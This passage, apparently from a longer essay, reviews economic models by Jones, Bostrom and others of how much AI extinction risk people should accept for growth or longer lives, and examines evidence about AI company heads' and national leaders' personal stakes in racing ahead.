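The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that could make everyone much richer or kill everyone. How much risk is worth taking depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption (the goods and services a person uses) stops making life better. Jones describes this with a standard utility function, a formula that turns a year's consumption c into a score for how good the year is:

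u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Death scores zero, and the constant ū makes life score higher than that. The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the less an extra dollar adds for someone who already has plenty. When γ is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the second term, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the score, which has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, the score stays below ū however rich people become.

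American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets ū to make a year of life worth six years of consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1, a year of life today scores 6. With γ at 2, ū is 7, and even infinite wealth would raise the score only from 6 to 7. The gain in the break-even formula is then 1 and the loss is 6, so nobody should risk more than one in seven, or 14.3%, to become infinitely rich.

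Jones's utility function gives these break-even risks for a permanent jump in consumption, if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level:

| New consumption (today = 1) | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 | 40% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Economies also grow without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and that all the extinction risk comes at the moment people start using the AI. The break-even risk is then 35% when γ is just above 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Slides from a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), give 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, but "2% or less" fits only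 a γ of 3.

The 33% comes from a simpler model in which society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Society should stop when it is worth 10 years of consumption, because 10 is the ratio of growth to risk. Under log utility this takes 40 years, in which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk reaches 33%. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

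If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5. That is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so society should never switch the AI on, even under log utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show how people with the same values could want either 40 years of AI or none because they disagree about one percentage point of yearly risk.

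### Why extra years tempt the rich more than extra money

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year would probably also produce new medicines. Jones therefore also models an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

The arithmetic for a γ of 2 shows where the increase comes from. In Jones's model the future loses 2% of its value each year, half because people may die and half because they are impatient. Its total value is then:

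- 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI.
- 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 342 with faster growth.
- 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458 with faster growth and half the death rate.

Growth adds about 5% to the value of the future, while growth and longer life together add 41%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the extra time. A future that loses 2% of its value a year is worth as much as 50 years at full value, and one that loses 1.5% is worth almost 67. Someone who wanted no extra consumption should still accept up to a 25% risk of extinction to halve the death rate, whatever their γ. Jones explains that lower mortality and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", because dying of cancer and being killed by AI are the same outcome for the person.

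Wealth therefore affects the risk a person should accept for growth very differently from the risk they should accept for a longer life. When γ is 2, a person who consumes c times the average should accept a risk of at most 1/(7c) in exchange for unlimited wealth.

| Consumption (average = 1) | Most to risk for unlimited wealth | Most to risk for half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.6% | 25% |
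| 1 | 14.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 25% |

Someone who already owns three televisions gains little from a fourth, but would still benefit from another 20 years of life. On this model, a billionaire should accept very little risk from an AI that promises only growth, but quite a lot from one that might slow ageing.

If company heads had the same beliefs and the same γ as everyone else, their wealth should therefore make them less willing than the public to gamble on growth. They could still gamble for money if they want it for power or rank, which the formula leaves out. They may also have a lower γ. Jones raises the possibility in his slides that entrepreneurs are not very risk averse, and the psychological tests of chief executives described in the previous section also suggest this. A founder whose γ is close to 1 would accept a 35% risk for faster growth, while a citizen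 whose γ is 3 would accept 1.9%, even if they agreed on every fact.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of consumption. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make human extinction a serious academic subject, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves greatly. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only the interests of people who already exist.

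In the simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it raises a person's expected lifespan if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever the risk p is below about 97%.

Bostrom headed his table of these results "Acceptable AI-risk", but when a reader objected, he replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, if its assumptions hold. A risk that raises life expectancy may still be unacceptable, because hardly anyone tries only to maximise their expected lifespan. As Bostrom points out, few people would flip a coin to double their remaining years or die at once,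 even if winning also brought an extra year.

A smaller benefit makes the effect of age easier to see. Let L be the years a person has left and G the years a treatment would add, and use the break-even formula, p\* = G/(L + G). For a gain of 20 years the results are:

| Years left | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 60 | 25% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 8 | 71% |

Older people have fewer years to lose, so the same gain justifies a bigger risk. This assumes that the treatment adds 20 years at any age. If it instead lengthened everyone's remaining life by half, the break-even risk would be 33% at every age. The treatment might also do little for someone who was already frail.

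If the treatment restored youth and gave everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 99.4%, and someone with 40 years left should accept up to 97.1%. These two people would almost always agree on whether to build superintelligence, but they could disagree sharply about when.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's later models let people wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Waiting also has a price, since some people die before the treatment arrives. In the basic version, someone with 40 years left has a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

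(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk.

If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a person with 40 years left should wait 9.4 years to launch, until the risk is down to 18.6%. If safety work halves the risk each year, the same person should wait 3.9 years, until it is down to 3.4%. But if safety work removes only 1% a year, this person should launch immediately at a 50% risk, because waiting achieves too little. A leader who wants to press ahead despite a high risk may therefore simply have factual doubts about how much safety research will accomplish.

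Bostrom's formula gives very different answers for people of different ages. With safety work removing 10% of the risk each year, they are:

| Years left | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 8 | 54% | No wait |

Real death rates rise with age, which makes the effects of a short delay even more unequal. Bostrom cites American life tables to support a yearly death rate of 0.05–0.08% for healthy people aged 20 to 25. He thinks superintelligence could give everyone that same rate, so a healthy 22-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting two years and should wait for nearly any reduction in risk.

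An eighty-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year, roughly the rate for American men of that age, has nearly a 12% chance of dying during the same two-year delay, which Shulman considered clearly worthwhile. If 1,400 years are at stake and the risk of launching now is 10%, a selfish eighty-year-old should refuse the delay even if it would make the launch perfectly safe.

### How much the high numbers depend on patience

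The 97% figure assumes that a person cares as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 40 more years are worth about 18 full years today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth for reasons other than impatience. Bostrom allows for this with the same kind of function Jones uses for consumption, but with a γ of only 0.26, taken from health economics studies. With the 3% discount, this lowers the break-even risk to about 35%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk goes back up to about 61%.

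These adjustments change the best waiting time less than they change the break-even risk. When Bostrom includes all three and assumes that safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, he finds that a society starting with a risk of 20% or more should wait one to 14 years and launch at a risk of 18–22%. That risk is still far higher than most people say they would accept.

In a more elaborate version, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. Amodei gave a similar reason for calling for a slowdown in 2026 and not in 2023. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, by 25% a year for the following year, and then more slowly. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about 1.3 years.

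The same calculations often favour going faster before that point. If superintelligence would otherwise be ready in five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best launch date comes 3.7 years early. Bostrom's slogan for speeding up and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast today would oppose the speed-up, but many of them would probably welcome the pause.

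Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress for illustration, not from data. His plan also works only if somebody can pause AI development in its late stages. He notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, which leaves little room for it to pause alone. A government pause could also backfire, he writes, for example by moving the work into military programmes or by becoming permanent. For these reasons, he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

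### Counting people who don't exist yet

An individual's death rate is far higher than the rate at which humanity faces extinction, so it makes sense for a selfish person to launch AI sooner than humanity should. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies this reasoning to the survival of the species. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, and safety work removes about 10% of the risk from AI each year, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is down to about 1%. Under nearly the same assumptions about safety work, Bostrom's person with 40 years left would launch at a risk of 18.6%.

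Binder concludes that sharing a new safety technique could increase the danger. If the technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, a selfish actor who had been waiting may launch, although humanity as a whole would do much better to wait until the risk falls to 1%. Shulman warns of the same problem with parties that act whenever the risk drops below some percentage.

In Jones's models, however, concern for future generations doesn't always favour caution. If AI brings only wealth, giving the distant future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. If it also halves death rates, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because longer lives make the population grow faster for ever and every later generation benefits. In an example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

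Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's work, describes a version of the model with two discount rates, one that people apply to their own later years and one that society applies to later generations. If people discount their own future by 1% a year and AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk is about 25%, even when society gives great weight to later generations.

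These high figures come from a choice between AI now and AI never. Future generations would lose a great deal if nobody ever developed the treatments, but hardly anything if the treatments arrived ten years later. They would lose everything if humanity went extinct. If delay is possible and would make the launch safer, concern for future generations should therefore usually favour waiting.

Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of running the AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only when γ was close to 1 and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. It raised the total value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowered it by around 0.4% in the bad ones. The pause did poorly in part because Houlden assumed that AI would bring 30% growth a year, so a six-month delay gives up a lot of growth, and that the pause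 would remove at most a tenth of the risk. He cautions against taking the numbers literally. He also allowed for 2% growth when the AI is switched off, which shortened the optimal length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 in the most affected case.

In Bostrom's basic timing model, even slight concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. For the person with 40 years left and an initial risk of 50%, with safety work removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, launching after 9.4 years gives the longest expected life, about 910 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that expected life for the sake of future people would wait almost 20 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

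### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, found Bostrom's paper alarming. His first objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did so much to establish. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in the paper, but Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets him publish a case for speed and then disown it when somebody objects. Häggström also thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first.

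Häggström's second objection is that people don't want what the model assumes they want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Noetel's survey partly supports him, though it offered people only 20 extra years.

His third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Changing the numbers in the model could not answer this objection, and the surgery comparison strengthens it, because surgeons get their patients' consent before operating.

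Bostrom replied to similar objections from other readers under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics, but he thinks it could be part of a more complicated view and that its implications are worth working out. He agreed that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, but said an analysis of the options can still inform it. He also argued that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people in future millennia.

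That last point is true, but a government can spend little on people who will live in the year 3000 and still think it would be terrible if nobody were alive then. Bostrom's answer about families is that grandparents may want a slower pace for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want a faster one for their parents' sake, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This may hold for a whole population, but it doesn't hold for an eighty-year-old leader, whose parents are almost certainly dead.

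Another objection to both Bostrom's and Jones's models is that they treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. By the same reasoning, killing 96% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be acceptable under the simplest of Bostrom's models. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the killing would also leave a terrible inequality between the dead and the survivors. But if anything, a 96% risk of extinction looks worse than killing 96% of people, since the survivors of the killing could still have descendants. Jones acknowledges that many people don't see the two kinds of risk as equal, and that the most risk they would accept could be lower than his estimates.

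### Do the models separate leaders from the public?

Everyone ages, so the wish for a longer life cannot by itself explain why decision-makers would want faster AI development than the public does. Amodei and Altman are in their early forties and have about as many years left as the average adult. Age could matter much more for President Trump, who turned 80 in 2026.

If people followed the years-left formula, older adults would also be the most in favor of fast AI development, but the polls described earlier show no consistent pattern like this. Bostrom says people's stated preferences needn't match their narrow self-interest, since they may love their grandchildren, doubt that the treatments will work, or misjudge what is good for them.

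He also concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose. Most heads of AI companies are neither old nor poor. Together with Jones's result about the rich, this means that if company heads and the public had the same beliefs and the same attitude to risk, ordinary self-interest should make most company heads more cautious than the public. Some other factor must outweigh self-interest for them to accept more risk than the public does.

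Different levels of confidence in the technology could lead decision-makers and the public to accept different risks. Suppose a company head and a citizen both have 40 years left, and both would value 20 more. The company head thinks a successful AI has a 90% chance of providing them, so the expected gain is 18 years and the break-even risk is 31%. The citizen thinks the chance is 10%, so the expected gain is 2 years and the break-even risk is 4.8%. The company head would therefore accept a 10% risk of catastrophe and the citizen would not, even though they agree on the risk and value their lives equally. Evidence about medicine could narrow their disagreement. A difference of this kind is plausible because Anthropic's staff expected far more from AI than other adults did, though their survey didn't ask about ageing.

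Doubt about access to the treatment has the same effect. A citizen might be sure that AI will produce a treatment but see only a one-in-ten chance of being able to afford it. Their break-even risk would again be 4.8%, against 33% for a leader who was certain to get it. Both could be right, so better evidence about the technology would not close this gap, though a credible promise to make the treatment available to everybody might.

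Old people who care about younger people can have a much lower break-even risk than those who care only about themselves. An eighty-year-old with 8 years left has a break-even risk of 71% for a 20-year gain. If this person cares equally about one grandchild who has 70 years left, and the treatment would give each of them 20 more, they stand to gain 40 years between them and lose 78. The break-even risk falls to 34%, about the same as for a selfish forty-year-old. So we can infer little about the risk a leader would accept from their age unless we also know whom they care about.

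Fame, profit and influence remain as possible reasons for haste. Bostrom mentions these personal stakes but leaves them out of his calculations.

Even a selfish leader should want much more spent on safety. Jones uses a common American estimate of $10 million for the value of a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In simulations where the risk of extinction varied between zero and 2%, a society that gave no weight to future generations should spend, on average, about 8% of its income on reducing that risk. In a third of the simulations the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little. Still, a wish to live longer doesn't easily explain why a leader would rush towards superintelligence and neglect safety, unless that leader thinks the danger is very small or safety work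 is useless.

Such a leader should also be keen on medical research that doesn't need superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than 10 years does now. Waiting 50 years might then make sense. If a leader were just as eager to race after progress against ageing, a longer life was probably not their main reason for hurrying.

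## What leaders say and own: legacy, wealth, national prestige and longer life

If company heads cared only about having money to spend and living longer, Jones's and Bostrom's calculations suggest that most of them should be more cautious than the public, but they may want other things too. Interviews, court testimony and securities filings contain a fair amount of evidence about four personal stakes: a place in history, a fortune, the prestige of one's country and a longer life. Most of this evidence shows what leaders stand to gain, but it rarely shows that the gain changes their decisions, since someone with $20 billion in AI shares may press ahead or slow down for reasons unrelated to the money.

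### A place in history

Elon Musk came close to giving a personal reason in July 2025, when he presented xAI's chatbot Grok 4. He predicted that AI far more intelligent than people would most likely be good for humanity. But according to Fortune (2025), he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". The previous October, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, he had put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, 2024).

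Musk's remark is weak evidence that he wants a legacy. Someone who wants to see superintelligence can watch a rival build it. Wanting to see it is a reason to hurry only for someone who fears dying first, and Musk was 54. "Reconciled" also suggests that he was accepting something he thought he couldn't prevent. Still, he found some personal consolation in an outcome that would be bad for everyone.

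Sam Altman has spoken more directly about his own motives. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked Altman whether he does the job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true". In Dina's paraphrase, he also said that he wanted to leave a mark, and that no other job was as interesting or had as much impact. Wanting to leave a mark favours speed if it means being the first to build superintelligence, but a person could also leave a mark by making superintelligence safe.

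Founders may also want to build superintelligence themselves without caring about fame. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) traces the leading companies to distrust of their rivals. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. People who think their rivals are careless have a public-spirited reason to finish first. They would act differently from fame-seekers only if a rival proved more careful than they were, since they would then let that rival win. No leading company has stepped aside for a rival, either because its founders want the credit or because they sincerely believe their own company is the safest.

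Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who campaigns for restraint on AI, describes much stranger motives. In a November 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he read out a report from a friend who had interviewed many of the top people at AI companies (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). When the friend pressed them about their motives, they said that digital life would inevitably replace biological life and that this would be good. The friend thought that underneath, they had an emotional desire to meet a being more intelligent than any they had met. According to the report, they felt they would die either way, so "they prefer to light it and see what happens".

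Harris also described a co-founder of a leading AI company who reportedly said he would clearly accelerate if there were a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia. If he meant it, he considers everybody dying no more than 4 times as bad as utopia is good, like the bolder of the two leaders in the first section.

Harris didn't name the friend or the co-founder. The friend was summarising many conversations, so perhaps no executive ever talked about lighting a fire. The podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, had heard an almost identical story about the 20% gamble from his own friend, who had spoken to the founder of what Bartlett called maybe the biggest AI company in the world. Bartlett's story may confirm Harris's, or both men may have heard about the same conversation. Harris also says that on some level these leaders all care about humanity.

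### Fortunes

Anthropic's founders became far richer on paper in November 2026, when the company first sold shares to the public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, puts each of the seven founders' holdings at about $20 billion. Each sold around $280 million of shares in the offering, about 1.4% of what they owned, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on how well Anthropic does. Amazon and Google have even more at stake, since together they own about $316 billion of the company.

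All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, which is evidence that they don't mainly want the money for themselves. In January Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". But Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the company's securities filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and says the timing and recipients are uncertain. A founder who kept the promise would still have about $4 billion. A higher share price would also mean more to give away, so a founder who cares about what the gifts will achieve could be tempted into the same haste as a greedy one.

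The most direct private statement about money comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who wrote in his journal in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), a judge quoted the line in her order sending Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to trial. At the trial in May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked him why he hadn't donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Bloomberg, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Newsday (2026) reports that Brockman had invested none of his own money.

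A private journal is better evidence of motive than an interview because its writer has no audience to impress. But Brockman's opponents in court chose this line to damage him, and he wrote it five years before ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his testimony that "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission". He also received his stake in 2018, when nobody could be confident of OpenAI's commercial success, and Daily Tribune (2026) reports that he testified he took no part in the board's vote on it. He now has nearly thirty times the billion he wrote about in 2017, so if money keeps him at OpenAI, he must want far more of it than he did then.

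Altman is a useful comparison because he owns no OpenAI shares directly. Dina reports that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment, that money used to motivate him a great deal, and that there is no more "stuff" he wants. If founders raced mainly to enrich themselves, Altman should have been noticeably more willing to slow down than Amodei. But Amodei, with about $20 billion at stake, was the first of the two to call for an immediate slowdown. Two people can't settle the question, and Brockman and OpenAI's investors, who stand to gain a lot from the company's growth, also influence what it does.

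Altman also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying that a listing would come at an "ill-advised moment" given the work needed on safety, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast the company moves. The delay is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't put its shareholders' wealth above everything. But it doesn't slow model development, and Altman loses very little by waiting because he has almost no shares to sell.

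Some people may want wealth to leave a legacy. Brockman testified that in 2017 Musk demanded a majority stake in OpenAI and planned to use the money to settle Mars, for which he wanted $80 billion (Fox 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*). Altman testified that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company after his death, Musk answered that "maybe I should pass it to my children" (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

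Altman and Brockman had good reason to make Musk look bad, since he was suing to remove them both. Musk accused them of stealing a charity. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from the trial that no AI leader can easily claim to be morally better than the others. Each man's statements about himself are safer evidence than his statements about his opponents.

### Being number one

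In July 2026, President Trump told reporters that "America's goal must be to dominate the future", which he said included being the number one superpower in AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by its director, Thomas Greminger, quotes the remark. It suggests that Trump values supremacy for its own sake, because a leader who only feared attack would not need to dominate. In the trust dilemma model, he would then put a high value on winning alone.

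He may have meant something less ambitious. Politicians often talk about being number one when they mean jobs or security. Trump's added comment that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period" is as ambiguous as a similar one he made in September. The joint guardrails he discussed with Xi in November don't show which he meant, since a president who wanted to dominate could accept guardrails that left his country ahead.

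China's leaders also have national ambitions for AI. The government's 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi regularly presents technology as part of the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". But in mid-July 2026, when Trump was talking about dominating the future, Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks. Harris argues that the Communist Party cares most about its survival and believes this depends on control, so it wants an uncontrollable AI no more than Americans do. Häggström likewise thinks Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. China could still race, though, because a party that wants to survive may also fear a rival with better AI.

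National prestige is less clearly a personal stake than the other three. A voter can take as much pride in American leadership as the president does, and many voters do want the United States to lead. If Trump cares more about it than they do, that is mainly a difference in values. Prestige becomes a personal stake to the extent that he expects special credit for it. Trump has linked the country's safety in AI to his own qualities, as when he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president.

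### Living to 150

Altman has put $180 million of his own money into Retro Biosciences, a startup that aims to add ten healthy years to the human lifespan. In 2018 he was also on the waiting list of Nectome, a company that wanted to preserve people's brains in the hope that a computer could one day run their minds. This suggests he was hoping for much more than ten extra years.

Other leaders have predicted that AI will produce such treatments. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and that this might double the human lifespan. According to Harris, some people building AI think that if it succeeds, it could reverse ageing and cure every disease, so they could live for ever.

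An investment or a prediction doesn't show that someone would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to get the treatment sooner. A leader could want a cure for ageing because it would help billions of people. Altman's investment in Retro might even give him less reason to hurry, since he could get ten more years from the company's work without superintelligence.

People who think the hope of a longer life drives the race reply that leaders would hide this motive or describe it in milder terms, because hardly anyone admits to wanting to live for ever, which sounds selfish or foolish. That may well be true, but leaders without the motive would be silent too, so a leader's silence isn't evidence for it. Their spending is more informative. If heads of government badly wanted to live longer, an obvious first step would be a huge programme of research on ageing, and neither the American nor the Chinese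 government has given such research anything like the priority it gives AI.

On 3 September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, privately discussing living longer as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025) quotes Putin's interpreter as saying that doctors would be able to keep transplanting organs, so people could grow younger and "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that people might live to 150.

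Reports differ about what Xi meant. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025), he said that some people born this century could live to 150, which would exclude him, as he was born in 1953. In Troianovski and Buckley's *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, he mused that people might soon live to that age, which could include him. Troianovski and Buckley also call the exchange small talk, and two men in their seventies could easily talk about living longer without planning to act on it.

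The reported conversation was about transplants and biotechnology, not AI. Putin's idea of replacing one organ after another is unlikely to stop ageing, which affects the whole body, as Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) pointed out. Novaya Gazeta Europe says that Putin has shown a growing interest in fighting ageing, so his remark was probably more than politeness. But Russia has little influence on the pace of frontier AI. The recording shows that Xi is willing to talk about long life, but not that he connects it with AI or would take a risk to get it.

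The argument that age matters rests on the lifespan calculations in the previous section, not on anything these leaders have said. By those calculations, a selfish old leader who expects a cure for ageing should prefer a serious risk of extinction to a long delay. A long pause would need the agreement of Trump, who is 80, and Xi, who is 73, and it could delay a cure until after they had died.

Only a leader who expects the treatments has this incentive. Trump has given no sign that he does, and his stated reasons for refusing to slow down have nothing to do with medicine. Concern for his children and grandchildren would also weaken the incentive.

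### Would a personal stake make a leader bolder?

Häggström rules out ignorance as an explanation for what the leading companies do. Altman has described "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and both he and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Häggström suggests four other explanations: the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway, the belief that one's own company must get there first for humanity's sake, a macho confidence that "we can handle it", and short-term market incentives.

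Only the market incentives clearly involve a personal stake, and even those affect companies as well as their owners. Legacy and longer life aren't on his list. He also warns that speculating about other people's psychology is fraught. His paper therefore supports the claim that knowing the danger isn't enough to stop a race, but gives little support to the idea that vanity or fear of death keeps the race going.

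Personal stakes could worsen a problem that the paper identifies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the highest risk of extinction he would accept from AI was 2%. Häggström observes that if a company head applied such a limit separately to each new model, the combined risk would soon exceed it. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Each release also brings revenue to the company and fame to the model's makers, which gives a leader a reason to approve the next one, however much risk the earlier ones have added.

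Several replies hold that the stakes should make leaders more careful. Leaders would die in a catastrophe too, nobody would be left to admire them, and people with large fortunes and famous names have more to lose than most. The break-even formula can show when these replies succeed. Let g be what a leader personally gains if all goes well, and h what the leader personally loses in a catastrophe, in the same units as the public gain G and the public loss L. The break-even risk becomes

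p\* = (G + g) / (G + g + L + h).

A personal stake raises the break-even risk when h/g is smaller than L/G, and lowers it when h/g is larger. The cautious leader in the first section counts the public loss as 20 times the public gain. If this leader's personal gain is four times the public gain, the results are:

| Personal loss as a multiple of the personal gain | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
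| 1 | 17.2% |
| 5 | 11.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 40 | 2.7% |

Without a personal stake, the leader's break-even risk would be 4.8%. So leaders who have something to lose are less bold than leaders who don't, but a stake makes this leader more careful only if the possible loss is more than 20 times the possible gain.

That could be true of a founder who wants money only to spend. A founder who has sold $280 million of shares can already buy almost anything, so another $20 billion would add very little, while dying would mean losing everything. But for a founder who values wealth as power or as a way of keeping score, doubling a fortune may feel about as good as losing it would feel bad. The multiple is then close to 1, and the fortune makes the founder much more willing to take risks. An old leader who hopes for a cure may have more to gain than to lose.

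The formula also leaves out anything a leader would lose by holding back. A large part of Anthropic's value depends on investors' hopes for its growth, so a founder who stopped alone could lose much of that $20 billion even without a catastrophe. For that founder, keeping the fortune is part of the gain from going ahead. A slowdown that bound every company would keep the founders from losing ground to rivals, but it could still lower the value of their shares.

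Harris argues that a leader might still see a legacy in an AI that destroyed the world. Someone who believes that AI will inevitably replace humanity might take pride in having built the replacement, and the head of a Chinese company might even be glad that it spoke Chinese. Harris contrasts this with nuclear war, which he thinks rivals could agree to prevent because it would be a defeat for everyone.

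Even if some leaders do feel this, ordinary fame probably matters more. Suppose the cautious leader would get as much satisfaction from having built humanity's successor as the public would get from AI going well. That would reduce the loss from a catastrophe from 20 to 19 times the gain from success, and raise the break-even risk only from 4.8% to 5%. If the same satisfaction came instead from fame after AI went well, the gain would double and the break-even risk would rise to 9.1%. Pride in having built a successor would change few decisions unless it offset most of the loss from a catastrophe.

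At least one old leader has taken the end of the world seriously. In a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, which The Singju Post also transcribed, Tristan Harris recalled that Ronald Reagan felt depressed for weeks after watching *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. Reagan was 72, the same age as Xi and Putin at the parade. Four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Tristan Harris thinks the film, which was also shown in the Soviet Union, helped make such agreements possible.

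Reagan had few years left and still cared about a catastrophe that might have come after his death. A treaty didn't require him to give up anything personally, though, such as the hope of a cure. His example is some evidence that old leaders aren't indifferent to the future, but it doesn't show what one would do if caution might shorten his own life.

### Changing the stakes

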